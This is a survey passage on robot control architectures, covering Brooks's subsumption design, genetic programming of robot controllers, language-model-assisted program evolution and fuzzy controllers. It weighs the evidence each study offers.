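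Under level 1, the robot tended to overshoot and come close enough to obstacles for Runaway to respond. Under level 2, it usually picked the most distant point in the room and reached it, even when people walked in front of it or it had to squeeze through a narrow gap. Sonar errors sometimes led it to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It then drove toward the wall until the push away from the wall cancelled the pull toward the goal, and stopped. After a few seconds, Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started searching for a new corridor.

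These trials show that a robot without a central model could move safely among people at a time when most robots worked in rooms where nothing moved. They are weaker evidence that the robot was reliable. Brooks did not count the runs or compare the robot with another in the same rooms. He also did not report any test with a sonar sensor or a layer disabled, although his requirements included coping with failed sensors and processors.

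### What the layers guarantee

Brooks's claim that a robot keeps its lower abilities when a higher layer fails follows from the wiring. A higher layer can override a lower one only by sending messages. If it crashes or takes too long, the messages stop, the time constant runs out, and the lower layer's commands get through again.

This does not help if the higher layer keeps sending bad commands, or if the fault is in level 0. The delay before the lower layer regains control can also be long. In Brooks's sample code, one command from Avoid suppresses Runaway for 20 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds in the 1985 version. The 1985 version also had a module called Grabber, which blocked the lower layers while level 2 took over the motors. Brooks acknowledged that this left the robot unable to avoid objects moving toward it for about two seconds. The 1986 design does not include Grabber.

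Brooks's other main claim was that an engineer can build and test a controller in steps. The 1986 robot supports this, since each level worked before the next was complete. But Brooks did revise level 0 between the two versions, replacing a single motor module with Turn and Forward and changing the force law from the fifth power of distance to the square. He also gave level 0 outputs that only level 2 used, and admitted in 1985 that he was not completely happy with this. Gat observed that the architecture does not enforce the layering method, and quoted a 1991 critique that it was not modular enough.

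### Genghis and the Behavior Language

A six-legged robot called Genghis is the best evidence for building a controller in steps. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) described how he built its controller in eight stages from 57 finite-state machines. Despite the word "evolved" in the title, he designed the network by hand.

Thirty-two of the machines are enough for walking. Thirty of them are six copies of a five-machine network, one for each leg, and the other two coordinate the legs. One of these two triggers the legs to lift in a fixed order. A lifted leg swings forward by reflex, and the other coordinating machine makes the remaining legs swing back slightly to compensate, which pushes the body forward. Another machine in the lifted leg's network then puts that leg down. No part of the controller stores a model of the robot's posture.

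With only these machines, Genghis pitched and rolled heavily on rough ground. Brooks added a layer that eased the load on any leg carrying too much weight. As the robot crossed a 5-centimetre obstacle, the standard deviation of its pitch readings over 12 seconds fell from 3.59 to 2.33, in the sensor's own units. But on a steep tilt, the lower legs carry more weight, so the new layer raised them and made the tilt worse. Instead of changing that layer, Brooks corrected the fault by adding another, made of two machines that inhibited it when the pitch was high. The standard deviation fell again, to 1.92. He did not say how many runs these numbers came from.

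Genghis also used a better form of suppression, which Brooks credited to his student Jonathan Connell. Each message from a higher layer blocked the usual source for only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer took over almost at once.

A network of 57 finite-state machines is hard to write directly. *The Behavior Language; User's Guide* (Brooks, 1990) introduced a language in which a programmer writes rules of the form "whenever this condition holds, do that", and a compiler turns each rule into a finite-state machine. The rules run in parallel, so, unlike in a T-R program, their order does not normally set their priority. Rules are grouped into behaviours and can share stored values within a behaviour, but behaviours can connect to each other only through declared inputs and outputs. In the 1986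 design, a new layer could tap into the interior of an old one. A program can also switch whole behaviours on and off, and it can use a "default" connection, which lets the older source override the newer one.

### The cost of keeping little state

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) justified keeping so little state by arguing that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense it "appropriately and often enough".

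Sonar often fails that test. If a smooth wall returns no echo, it is missing from the Sonar module's map, so Feelforce calculates no push from it and Collide sends no halt signal. Level 1 doesn't help, because Avoid uses the same push. Having several layers helps if one of them stops, but not if the sensor they share misses an obstacle.

Remembering the wall would help, but Gat recommended that the fast, reactive part of a controller keep such information only for a short, fixed time. If the limit is two seconds and the "wall" was a person who has since walked away, the robot avoids an empty space for at most two seconds. In *On the Role of Stored Internal State* (1993), Gat had argued that longer-lived information, such as a map or a plan, should guide a robot's actions but not control them directly, because immediate control needs current sensor readings.

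Subsumption robots could still use maps. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, which Brooks describes, wandered along walls and corridors and assigned a small group of finite-state machines to each landmark it detected. Groups for neighbouring landmarks were linked. When Toto was given a destination, that landmark's group sent a signal through the links. Once it reached the group for the robot's current position, the signal indicated which way to go next. Toto's model of the building was therefore spread across the machines that used it, and the reactive layers still handled obstacles. Connell's can-collecting robot Herbert, by contrast, kept no state for longer than three seconds.

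### Situated automata and motor schemas

Rosenschein and Kaelbling found a different way to do without a central model at run time. Their approach, situated automata, used formal logic to design the controller but not to run it. A designer might prove, for example, that a certain wire is on only when the way ahead is clear. An observer can then say that the robot "knows" the way is clear when the wire is on, although the circuit does not store or manipulate any such statement. Brooks credited the approach with the insight that the logic can be "compiled away", leaving simple circuits with a little timing.

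Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, used no layers. Each of his motor schemas is a small process with one aim, such as reaching a goal or avoiding a particular obstacle. It produces a velocity with a direction and a strength, and the robot moves according to the sum of these velocities. Brooks's Avoid module also adds a heading to a push, but Arkin made addition the general rule and let the robot start and stop schemas as its surroundings changed. An uncertain sighting could produce a weaker push than a definite one.

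Arkin's robot HARV followed corridors and found its way around obstacles outdoors, at about 10 centimetres a second. It could get stuck where the forces cancelled, just as Brooks's robot did. One of Arkin's remedies was a schema that added a small random push. Another was to let a schema weaken itself. If an obstacle blocks a pavement, for example, the schema that keeps the robot on the pavement can relax until the robot has gone around. In a corridor the same relaxation would send the robot into a wall, so the robot has to stop and get another route from a planner.

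## Control programs bred by genetic programming

Nilsson and Brooks both relied on a person to think of the rules. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a computer to find them by search. The programmer would write a fitness function, which scores how well a program does its task, and the computer would breed programs until one scored well. Koza called the method genetic programming, and by 1992 he was using it to write programs for simulated robots.

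### Breeding a program

The computer has to be able to cut programs up, rejoin them and still get valid programs, so Koza wrote each program as a tree. Functions, such as comparisons, sit where the tree branches, and sensor readings, numbers and motor commands sit at the tips. A common function in his robot programs was IFLTE, short for "if less than or equal". IFLTE(a, b, c, d) carries out c if a is less than or equal to b, and d otherwise.

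Suppose the dock robot has range finders on three sides. Two programs for it might be:

```
A:  IFLTE(ahead, 0.5, turn-left, drive)
B:  IFLTE(left-side, 1, turn-right,
          IFLTE(right-side, 1, turn-left, drive))
```

Program A turns the robot left if anything is within half a metre ahead. Program B steers it away from things on either side but lets it hit whatever is in front. Koza measured a program's length in points, counting every function and every tip, so A has 5 points and B has 9.

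Breeding goes as follows:

1. The computer generates a population of random programs.
2. It runs each program in a simulator and works out its fitness.
3. It picks parents, favouring those with better scores. It copies some of them unchanged and crosses the others in pairs.
4. The offspring form the next generation, and the computer returns to step 2 until a program succeeds or the allotted generations run out.

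To cross two programs, the computer picks a random place in each and swaps the branches that start there. If it picks "drive" in A and the inner IFLTE in B, the offspring are:

```
IFLTE(ahead, 0.5, turn-left,
      IFLTE(right-side, 1, turn-left, drive))
IFLTE(left-side, 1, turn-right, drive)
```

The first offspring avoids things both ahead and on the right, which neither parent did. The second has lost B's response to things on the right and will probably leave few descendants. Many researchers also use mutation, which replaces a branch with a new random one.

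The computer could also have put "turn-left" where A has 0.5, and IFLTE would then have to compare a distance with a motor command. Koza therefore required closure, which meant that every function had to accept any value that any other part of a program could return. In his robot programs, a motor command moved the robot and also returned a number, so every swap produced a program that would run, even if it controlled the robot badly.

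Before a run, a person chooses five things: the tips, the functions, the fitness function, settings such as population size, and the rule for stopping and picking a winner. The tips and functions are the primitives, the parts from which the search can build a program. Much of the argument over genetic programming has been about how much of the solution these five choices already contain.

### Pushing a box to the wall

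In *Automatic Programming of Robots Using Genetic Programming*, Koza and Rice (1992) used a task that another group had already given to a learning robot. A simulated robot with 12 sonar sensors had to push a box from the middle of an irregular room to a wall. The evolved programs could use the sonar readings, test whether the robot had bumped into something or got stuck, move forward, and turn. Each program ran from four starting positions, for at most 350 steps each time. Its fitness depended only on how far the box was from the nearest wall at the end of each run.

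With a population of 500, a program of 305 points in generation 45 succeeded from all four positions. By then the computer had produced about 23,000 programs, including the random first generation, and together they could have taken up to 32 million steps. A physical robot taking one step a second would have needed just over a year to take that many.

In a second version of the task, with a population of 2,000, a program of 207 points succeeded in generation 20. This took fewer generations than the first version but more programs, about 42,000. Koza and Rice reported only one run of this version, so the result doesn't show how often such runs would fail. Success from the four positions that guided the breeding also doesn't show that a program would succeed from other positions.

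Sridhar Mahadevan and Connell, the builder of the can-collecting robot Herbert, developed the rival system. It used reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from rewards which of them work. Koza and Rice objected that it had needed 13 human decisions. For example, Mahadevan and Connell had divided the task into finding the box, pushing it and getting free when stuck, and had written a separate reward for each part.

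The charge is partly fair, because Koza's programs evolved without being given a division of the task into parts, and a single score covered all of it. But Koza and Rice themselves chose the primitives, the starting positions and the score. Their method also needed a simulator in which tens of thousands of bad programs could fail harmlessly, whereas Mahadevan and Connell's system also learned on a physical robot.

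### Koza's wall follower and Matarić's code

Koza's other robot task was to follow the walls of a room, as Matarić's robot Toto did. He scored each program by how many of the 56 floor tiles along the walls the simulated robot touched within 400 steps, and the search found a program that made the robot touch them all. Matarić had built her controller from separate behaviours in the subsumption style, and Koza presented his result as evidence that evolution could produce such a controller without a designer.

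Brooks examined this claim in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992) and pointed out that Koza had picked the primitives after reading Matarić's code. Matarić had already worked out which quantities matter for following a wall, so the search only had to find an arrangement of them. That is a much smaller achievement than finding the program from nothing.

Brooks also compared the programs' sizes, counting 157 nodes in Koza's evolved program and 942 in Matarić's. This sixfold difference is weak evidence that evolution writes more concise programs than people do. Matarić's total included debugging code, and her program had to run a physical robot, while Koza's only had to work in a simulation.

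Other researchers adopted the task. In *Variations in Evolution of Subsumption Architectures Using Genetic Programming*, Ross, Daida and colleagues (1996) considered it as a benchmark for the field and analysed the space of programs the search must explore.

### Reynolds's corridor

Craig Reynolds, a computer-graphics researcher known for his simulated flocks of birds, left more of the robot's design to evolution. In *Evolution of Corridor Following Behavior in a Noisy World* (1994), he bred programs to steer a simulated vehicle along a corridor without touching the sides. The vehicle moved forward at a steady speed, so a program only had to compute how far to turn at each step.

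Koza's robot had 12 sensors in fixed directions. Reynolds supplied a function that measured the distance to an obstacle in whatever direction the program specified. A program could call it once or many times, so evolution determined the number of sensors and where they pointed. Reynolds added noise to the range readings and the steering to eliminate programs that worked only under exact conditions.

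His runs produced programs that could aim their own sensors and follow the corridor. In *The Difficulty of Roving Eyes* (1994), Reynolds compared this design with one in which the programs read a fixed set of sensors, and found the task much easier with fixed sensors. The vehicle and corridor were the same kind, but a person had settled more of the fixed-sensor design beforehand, which supports Brooks's point about Matarić's code.

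### Evolved teleo-reactive programs

Genetic programming can also produce Nilsson's ordered rules. *Development of Block-Stacking Teleo-Reactive Programs using Genetic Programming* (Srinivasan, 2002) applied it to block stacking, the task over which Ginsberg and Chapman had argued. The primitives were simple: a test for whether one block is on top of another, and a command that moves a block to another block's column. Evolved programs stacked four blocks in a set order from as many as 500 random starting arrangements, and other runs succeeded with five and six blocks.

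Four blocks can form only 73 different sets of stacks, if it doesn't matter where on the table each stack stands. The 500 random cases probably included nearly all of them, so they could not show whether the program would work on a new arrangement.

Srinivasan also tried to breed programs with the regression property, in which each rule normally brings about the condition of a higher one. These attempts largely failed, probably because many rule lists without the property also leave the blocks in the right order, and a score based on the final stack does not distinguish them from lists that have it. Nilsson's programmer gets the property by working backwards from the goal, which the search does not do. Rewarding programs for using fewer moves also had little success. It produced one good program, which Srinivasan attributed to chance.

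A year later, *Evolving Hierarchical and Recursive Teleo-Reactive Programs through Genetic Programming* (Kochenderfer, 2003) let each program have up to three subprograms, which could call one another and the main program. Such calls can continue forever, so Kochenderfer limited their depth according to the number of blocks. With a population of 60,000 and a few days of computing on a Sun workstation, the search found two completely general solutions to block stacking. These are better evidence than Srinivasan's four-block programs because they work for any number of blocks. They also suggest that evolutionary search, given enough computing time, can make use of recursion, which Nilsson had valued for keeping handwritten programs short.

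### Soccer teams

RoboCup, an international robot soccer contest, offered a harder test than moving blocks, which stay where a robot puts them. In its league for simulated players, the players receive noisy information about only part of the field and have to act in real time. Nearly all the teams at the 1997 contest used strategies that people had written, but the University of Maryland entered a team whose strategy came from genetic programming. Luke describes this team in *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97*.

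Each player had two program trees, one for moving and one for kicking, and a few handwritten rules determined which to run. In the team that Maryland submitted, all eleven players used the same pair. Luke wanted to build the trees from general operations on directions and distances, but early tests suggested that this had little chance of working. His group therefore supplied functions such as "go to the ball" and "kick to the most advanced teammate likely to receive it". The group wrote the ball interception by hand because attempts to evolve it had failed. Luke gave every function a type instead of relying on closure, so that the search could not put a distance where a yes-or-no answer belonged.

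The group also had to revise its fitness function. The first version rewarded possession, successful passes and the position of the ball as well as goals, and whole populations settled into poor play. The most common form was "kiddie soccer", in which every player chases the ball and kicks it towards the goal. The group then scored teams on goal difference alone, in matches against other teams from the same population of 128. Players eventually began to hang back in defence, spread out and pass.

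Luke, Hohn and colleagues report that Maryland won its first two matches 5–2 and 17–0, then lost 6–1 and 16–4. Koza wrote to fellow researchers that the success showed genetic programming was the right approach "when the task really gets difficult". The wins show that an evolved strategy could beat some handwritten ones. But the final run took several months, so the group could not repeat it, and Luke called his observations about the teams' development anecdotal. People had also written many of the skills the strategy relied on.

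At the next year's contest, Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, tried to do without those skills. Their programs used basic readings, such as the ball's distance and direction, and the simulator's own commands to turn, dash and kick. Evolution was "remarkably slow" at producing programs that could run to the ball and kick it, so they added simple subroutines for this at the start. These took about two hours to write, and the search could then change them.

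Most of the effort went into the fitness score, which gave a team credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponent's half, scoring and, finally, winning. Each achievement was worth more than all the lesser ones combined, so a team that could score goals gained almost nothing by staying close to the ball. This weighting may be why a detailed fitness score worked here when Luke's had failed. Teams also faced harder opponents as they improved, starting with an empty field and ending with the 1997 champions.

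Darwin United won one match, lost one and drew one, and 17 teams finished above it. It drew with a much stronger side by using an offside trap that had evolved in games against the champions. Andre and Teller argued that it is easier to specify good behaviour than to program it. Their result partly supports this, since they got a middling team from very little handwritten code. But their specification contained much knowledge about how to learn soccer, whereas Koza's box-pushing score had needed nothing comparable.

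### Programs or networks

Brooks proposed breeding robot controllers in a language called GEN, which would compile into his Behavior Language. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) agreed with him that hand design was reaching its limits, because the number of possible interactions between layers grows faster than the number of layers. But they argued for evolving neural networks instead of programs.

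One objection was that a program treats control as a series of snapshots, turning each set of readings into a set of motor commands. Harvey and colleagues saw a robot and its surroundings as two systems that continuously disturb each other. They preferred networks whose signals take time to travel and can loop back, so that earlier events keep affecting what the robot does.

This objection applies only to programs without memory, such as the two for the dock robot above. Each of Andre and Teller's players had ten memory cells that its program could read and write, and the cells kept their contents from one moment to the next.

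Another objection was to building controllers from high-level primitives, such as whole behaviours. Harvey and colleagues pictured the possible controllers as a landscape, with similar controllers close together and better ones on higher ground. Evolution climbs most easily where a small change in the controller makes a small change in its score, but swapping one whole behaviour for another can make the score drop sharply. Large primitives also reflect the designer's prejudices about how to do the task, and they rule out solutions that need smaller ones.

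Finally, they wanted to add noise inside the controller, because noise blurs the fitness landscape and makes its cliffs less steep. They found this easy to justify in a network that represents a physical device, but not in the middle of a high-level program.

To support their case, they evolved networks for a simulated robot with two wheels and six touch sensors. In one experiment, they scored each network by how far the robot got from its starting point in a cluttered office, using the worst result from several attempts. After 50 generations with a population of 40, the search had produced networks that drove the robot straight at full speed in open space and turned it when it met an obstacle. The search tested about 2,000 networks, less than a tenth of the number of programs Koza and Rice had needed.

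Harvey and colleagues showed that evolution can build a useful network from low-level parts without enormous populations. However, we can't conclude that programs would have done worse, because they did not breed programs for their own robot, and wandering around an office is easier than pushing a box to a wall.

The soccer teams give mixed evidence on primitives. Luke found low-level ones unworkable with the computing time he had, while Andre and Teller made them work with a carefully designed score and some starter code. The level of the primitives is a separate choice from whether to use a program or a network. Lee (1997), in *Evolving Robots*, used genetic programming with parts almost as simple as a network's: sensor readings, thresholds between 0 and 1, comparisons and logical operations. The evolved controllers avoided obstacles, explored, pushed a box and circled it, and he later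 ran them on a small physical robot.

Lee also argued for programs. For harder tasks, he evolved simple behaviours separately, then evolved another program, an arbitrator, to choose between them. One arbitrator switched between circling a box and pushing it, so that the robot moved the box towards a light. Lee said the resulting system was easy to maintain and that its designer could understand it. Harvey and colleagues compared one of their evolved networks to a bowl of spaghetti, although they could still relate the network to the robot's behaviour.

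The arbitrator had an advantage, but it required Lee to decide how to divide the task. Koza and Rice had criticized Mahadevan and Connell for making the same kind of decision. Without such a division, an evolved program of several hundred points can be as hard to follow as a network, so the clarity Lee described may come as much from his division of the task as from the use of programs.

### Language models propose the changes

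Crossover cuts programs at random points, and most of the offspring are no better than their parents. Recent systems keep the cycle of scoring and selection but have a large language model write the new versions. The model was trained on a large amount of human code, so it can make changes that suit the task, such as making a lander brake earlier when the score report shows hard landings.

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) used a model that also received images of how each program behaved. On two standard control benchmarks, its programs performed about as well as neural networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method.

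Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o write Python programs to land a simulated spacecraft. The best program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three stages. High up, it fires the main engine only if the craft is falling faster than 1.0, in the simulator's units. The limit drops to 0.5 in the middle stage and 0.2 near the ground.

This program landed successfully in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for a PPO network trained for about as many simulated steps. The network had a higher average reward, 214 against 144, because the program's failures were worse. The difference in landings is weak evidence in favour of programs. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten trials, and if the success rates also come from ten trials, the difference is one landing.

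Their comparison of three search methods, each of which made about 45 requests to the model, is more informative. Two methods gave the model little information about why programs failed, and reached average rewards of 6 and 9. The third supplied statistics on each program's flights, an analysis of its failures and hints about the task, and reached 67. Human knowledge therefore still makes a large difference, though it now enters through the hints and the model's training as well as through the primitives.

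*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, July 2026) applied the approach to a robot arm solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires many moves in the right order. The system keeps one best program. In each generation, a language model makes a series of small edits to that program, using a list of rejected edits to avoid repeating them. The model also tries larger rewrites, then crosses the best result of the small edits with the best of the larger rewrites. The winner starts the next generation.

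The system beat two earlier evolutionary methods on the Tower of Hanoi and on simulated household chores, including with objects and rooms that had not appeared during the search. Both earlier methods were designed to evolve reward functions, and Sygkounas and colleagues had to adapt them to evolve control programs, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. Without the evolutionary search, the language model's programs solved neither task. The best Tower of Hanoi program also ran on a physical arm.

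Koza wrote the fitness function himself and left the program to the computer. In MEMENTO, by Sygkounas and colleagues, a language model also writes candidate fitness functions. A language model then judges the candidates several times, and a majority vote decides which one to use. The system chooses this function before it starts improving the robot's program and does not change it afterwards. It records how often the robot completes the task but does not use this figure in the search, so a badly chosen fitness function could steer the search towards programs that score well but fail at the task.

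## Fuzzy controllers: rules stated in words

Fuzzy control began with tasks that an operator can already do and explain in words, whereas Koza's method suits tasks that somebody can score but does not know how to program. The difficulty is that in a rule such as "if the wall is near, turn away", "near" has no exact boundary. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed letting a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Within ten years, engineers were building controllers from rules whose conditions could be partly true.

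### From "near" to a steering angle

Suppose the dock robot has a wall on its right, and an experienced driver offers two rules:

1. If the wall is near, turn 30 degrees left.
2. If the wall is far, do not turn.

An ordinary program needs a cut-off between "near" and "far". If the cut-off is 65 centimetres, the robot turns 30 degrees when the wall is 64 centimetres away but does not turn when it is 66 centimetres away.

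A fuzzy controller replaces the cut-off with a membership function, which gives the degree to which a word fits each possible reading. Let "near" be 1 at 0.3 metres or less and 0 at 1.0 metre or more, and fall in a straight line in between. "Far" is the complement of "near", or 1 minus its degree. If the wall is 0.6 metres away, then:

- near = (1.0 − 0.6) / (1.0 − 0.3) = 0.57
- far = 1 − 0.57 = 0.43

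These degrees are also the strengths of the two rules. A T-R program would carry out only the first rule that applied, but a fuzzy controller uses both. It averages their actions, giving each a weight equal to its rule's strength:

turn = (0.57 × 30 + 0.43 × 0) / (0.57 + 0.43) = 17 degrees

Engineers call this last step defuzzification because it converts several partly applicable rules into one exact command. The robot now steers smoothly, since moving one centimetre changes the turn by less than half a degree.

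The range finder reads exactly 0.6 metres, and the 0.57 is a measure of how well the word "near" fits that distance, not a probability.

A rule can also have several conditions. In Zadeh's scheme, "A and B" is true to the smaller of the two degrees, "A or B" to the larger, and "not A" to 1 minus the degree of A. Suppose the driver wants a turn of 45 degrees if the wall is near and the robot is fast, 30 degrees if the wall is near and the robot is slow, and no turn if the wall is far. If the robot's speed is fast to degree 0.75 and slow to degree 0.25, the three rules have strengths of 0.57, 0.25 and 0.43, and the weighted average of their turns is 27 degrees.

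### A steam engine in London

Seto Assilian, a student of Ebrahim Mamdani at Queen Mary College in London, was the first to use fuzzy control on a real machine, a model steam engine. Assilian's 1974 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, describes an earlier attempt to train a learning controller by having it copy a human operator, which worked badly. Assilian concluded that operators can describe a strategy in words but have trouble turning it into consistent numbers, and decided to give the computer the words instead.

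Every 10 seconds, the computer measured how far the boiler pressure and the engine speed were from their targets, and how fast each was changing. It could then adjust the heater by up to seven steps and the throttle by up to two. Assilian, who was also the operator, wrote 11 rules for the heater and 11 for the throttle, using words such as "positive big" and "negative small".

The program worked out how strongly the rules supported each possible adjustment and chose the one with the most support, or the midpoint if there was a tie. Under Assilian's final rules and tables, for example, a steady pressure one step below its target is "slightly below target" to degree 0.8, which calls for raising the heater four steps, and "at the target" to degree 0.6, which calls for no change. The first has more support, so the heater goes up four steps. When the pressure is one step higher, the degrees are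 0.3 and 1, and the heater stays as it is. The steam engine's controller could therefore jump from one command to another even though its rules were fuzzy. A weighted average of the rules' actions would have raised the heater about two steps in the first case and one in the second.

In the first trials, the pressure rose well but wandered once it reached the target. Assilian found the cause using a monitoring program's record of which rules contributed to each action. One rule left the heater setting unchanged whenever the pressure was near the target and changing slowly, even if it was drifting away. Assilian restricted this rule to steady pressure, strengthened two others and added four. Two throttle rules could hold the speed just off its target, so Assilian deleted them. The second version had 24 rules and controlled both pressure and speed well.

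The order of the rules made no difference, unlike in a T-R program, so Assilian could add a new one anywhere. The pattern of support also helped with debugging. Two separate peaks meant rules contradicted each other, and a single low peak meant no rule fitted the situation well.

Assilian judged the result comparable to that of a conventional digital controller built for the same engine. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted in 1999), Mamdani and Assilian called it "far better than expected". The experiment shows that a short list of verbal rules can control two linked quantities in a real machine. It is weaker evidence that rules from just anyone would work, because the person who wrote these knew the engine thoroughly, ran the tests and corrected the mistakes. Assilian also tried more elaborate rules that took account of pressure and speed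 together, but the engine reached its targets no sooner.

### Flakey blends its behaviours

C. C. Lee's 1990 survey, *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, lists the steam engine directly after two papers in which Zadeh set out the idea. Larger machines followed, and in 1987 a fuzzy system began driving trains in Sendai, Japan. By the early 1990s SRI was using fuzzy rules on Flakey, the robot for which Rosenschein and Kaelbling had generated provably correct programs.

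The robot Flakey had to reach the places it was sent to while avoiding obstacles it did not know about. *A Fuzzy Controller For Flakey, An Autonomous Mobile Robot* (Saffiotti, Ruspini and Konolige, 1993) describes a controller that blends both behaviours into one series of commands. *Fuzzy logic-based planning and reactive control of autonomous mobile robots* (Ruspini, 1995) explains that a robot needs both because it must pursue stated goals and also meet the unstated requirement of responding to unexpected events. Saffiotti and colleagues cite an earlier fuzzy controller for a model car, which Sugeno and Nishida published in 1985.

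In a reply printed with Elkan's *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), Hamid Berenji of NASA explained that the controller combined the rules' recommendations according to how relevant each rule was to the robot's surroundings and current goals.

Suppose the dock robot must turn 20 degrees right to face its dock, but an obstacle 0.6 metres away on the same side calls for a turn of 30 degrees left. If avoidance is weighted by the degree to which the obstacle is near (0.57), and docking by the degree to which it is far (0.43), the blended command is 0.57 × 30 − 0.43 × 20, or about 9 degrees left. When the obstacle is 0.72 metres away, the two recommendations cancel and the robot drives straight ahead. Beyond that distance, it turns towards the dock. Under subsumption, one command replaces the other, so the robot would turn either 30 degrees left or 20 degrees right.

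Arkin's motor schemas also combined recommendations, by adding velocities. Flakey's designers could set the weights with fuzzy rules about the situation, which made it easier to specify when each behaviour should count.

Blending can also output a command that no single rule produces. If a chair is directly ahead, one rule may output a turn of 30 degrees to the left and another a turn of 30 degrees to the right. If the rules have equal strength, the average is zero and the robot drives into the chair. Assilian's method of taking the midpoint of a tie would have the same result. Averaging two heater settings is usually safe, but a robot's designer has to add a rule that makes the robot prefer one side.

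In July 1992 Flakey entered the first robot competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in San Jose, California. Twelve teams competed in three events, and Flakey came second to CARMEL, a robot from the University of Michigan. Members of both teams compared the two robots in *CARMEL vs. Flakey* (Congdon, Huber and colleagues, 1993). The result shows that a robot with blended fuzzy behaviours could compete with the best of its day, but not how much the blending contributed, because the two teams approached the whole problem very differently.

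### Elkan's explanation of the success

By 1994 manufacturers were putting fuzzy controllers into camcorders and car transmissions, while logicians still disputed the theory behind them. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the controllers' success had little to do with fuzzy logic.

Elkan found that nearly all the fuzzy controllers shared three features. They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. Each rule went directly from sensor readings to a command, so no rule depended on another's conclusion. Engineers or learning algorithms had adjusted the numbers in the rules until the machine worked well. These features make it easier to tell which part of a controller to change when the only evidence is the whole machine's performance. In a small controller without chains of reasoning, changing one rule has a limited effect, and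 a small change to a number changes the behaviour only slightly. Elkan concluded that other kinds of rules with adjustable numbers would have worked just as well.

The three-rule example above supports this. If the controller multiplies the two degrees in an "and" condition instead of taking the smaller, the rules' strengths become 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43, and the turn falls from 27 degrees to 24. But an engineer who kept the original method could get almost the same turn by lowering the 45 degrees in the first rule to 38. Tuning can therefore hide the effect of an arbitrary choice of logic, at least at one distance and speed.

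B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University pointed to a similar result in his reply to Elkan. Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s, attached numbers to its rules to express uncertainty. When two researchers made these numbers much coarser, Mycin solved its test cases as well as before. Its medical knowledge mattered more than how it combined the numbers.

Elkan also attacked the logic itself. In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B" are two ways of saying "if A, then B". If A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4, Zadeh's operators give the first a degree of 0.8 and the second a degree of 0.6. Elkan proved that if the two must always agree, then the degrees of any two statements must either be equal or add up to 1, which would rule out a continuous range of degrees.

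Zadeh replied that the equivalence relies on the law of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, and that fuzzy logic does not accept it. George Klir and Bo Yuan called it absurd to impose an extra requirement on a system and then blame the system for the result. Their objection seems right, although Elkan had a practical worry that somebody simplifying a large set of fuzzy rules might use such an equivalence without noticing. *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) revisited the proofs 13 years later to clarify their meaning. The dispute hardly affects controllers, as Elkan himself said, because they do not reason in long chains.

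Elkan's other evidence was a search of a database of more than 1.3 million technical papers, which found no expert system in regular use, such as a program for diagnosis or scheduling, that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to handle uncertainty. He thought the cause was fuzzy logic's fixed rules for "and" and "or". Suppose the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Fuzzy logic gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5, but the two clues support each other, so the answer should be higher.

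Zadeh named several counterexamples, including the medical program Cadiag-2, but Elkan answered that Cadiag-2 was still in clinical trials. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic* (2008), Serchuk rejected the distinction between controllers and expert systems as unfounded. But he also thought supporters of fuzzy logic still had to explain why it was the right way to model vagueness.

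The best replies concerned control. Berenji argued that fuzzy controllers have few rules because they are fuzzy, since each condition covers a wide range of readings and the controller fills in the gaps between rules. Mamdani compared them with the standard industrial controller, which adds up terms for the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Adjusting one setting of that controller changes its response everywhere, whereas an engineer can change one rule in a fuzzy controller and affect only nearby situations. The fuzzy controller's response still varies smoothly from one situation to the next.

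Elkan agreed that this smooth filling-in was an important advantage, but doubted that it could reduce the knowledge needed for a complex task by more than a factor of about ten. Zadeh agreed that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, as a system of reasoning, plays "a very minor role in fuzzy control", so the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The important feature is that the conditions overlap and change gradually. Berenji was right that this helps to keep the rules few, but it does not require Zadeh's logic, as Elkan pointed out.

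### Evolving rules for following a wall

Elkan expected trouble as fuzzy controllers grew, and mobile robots soon provided a test. *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation* (Saffiotti, 1997) surveyed what was already a sizeable body of work. One difficulty was that an expert cannot easily state a rule for every combination of readings from several sensors, so researchers had computers adjust the membership functions of existing rules or search for the rules themselves.

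In the late 1990s Frank Hoffmann of Berkeley worked on a robot with five sonar sensors that had to follow walls and get out of dead ends. His paper *Soft Computing Techniques for the Design of Mobile Robot Behaviours* describes a controller with eight inputs. Five were distances, each described by one of four fuzzy words or a fifth for "no echo". The other three indicated whether there was an obstacle to the left, ahead or to the right. This makes 5⁵ × 2³, or 25,000, combinations of conditions, far too many to write rules for by hand.

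Hoffmann used an evolutionary search in which a rule could leave out any input. A rule that used only one distance covered 5,000 of the 25,000 input combinations. If a general rule and a more specific one both applied, the specific one took priority, so the search could start with a few broad rules and add exceptions. If no rule applied, the system created one, usually by copying it from a more successful controller. The final controllers normally had fewer than 200 rules.

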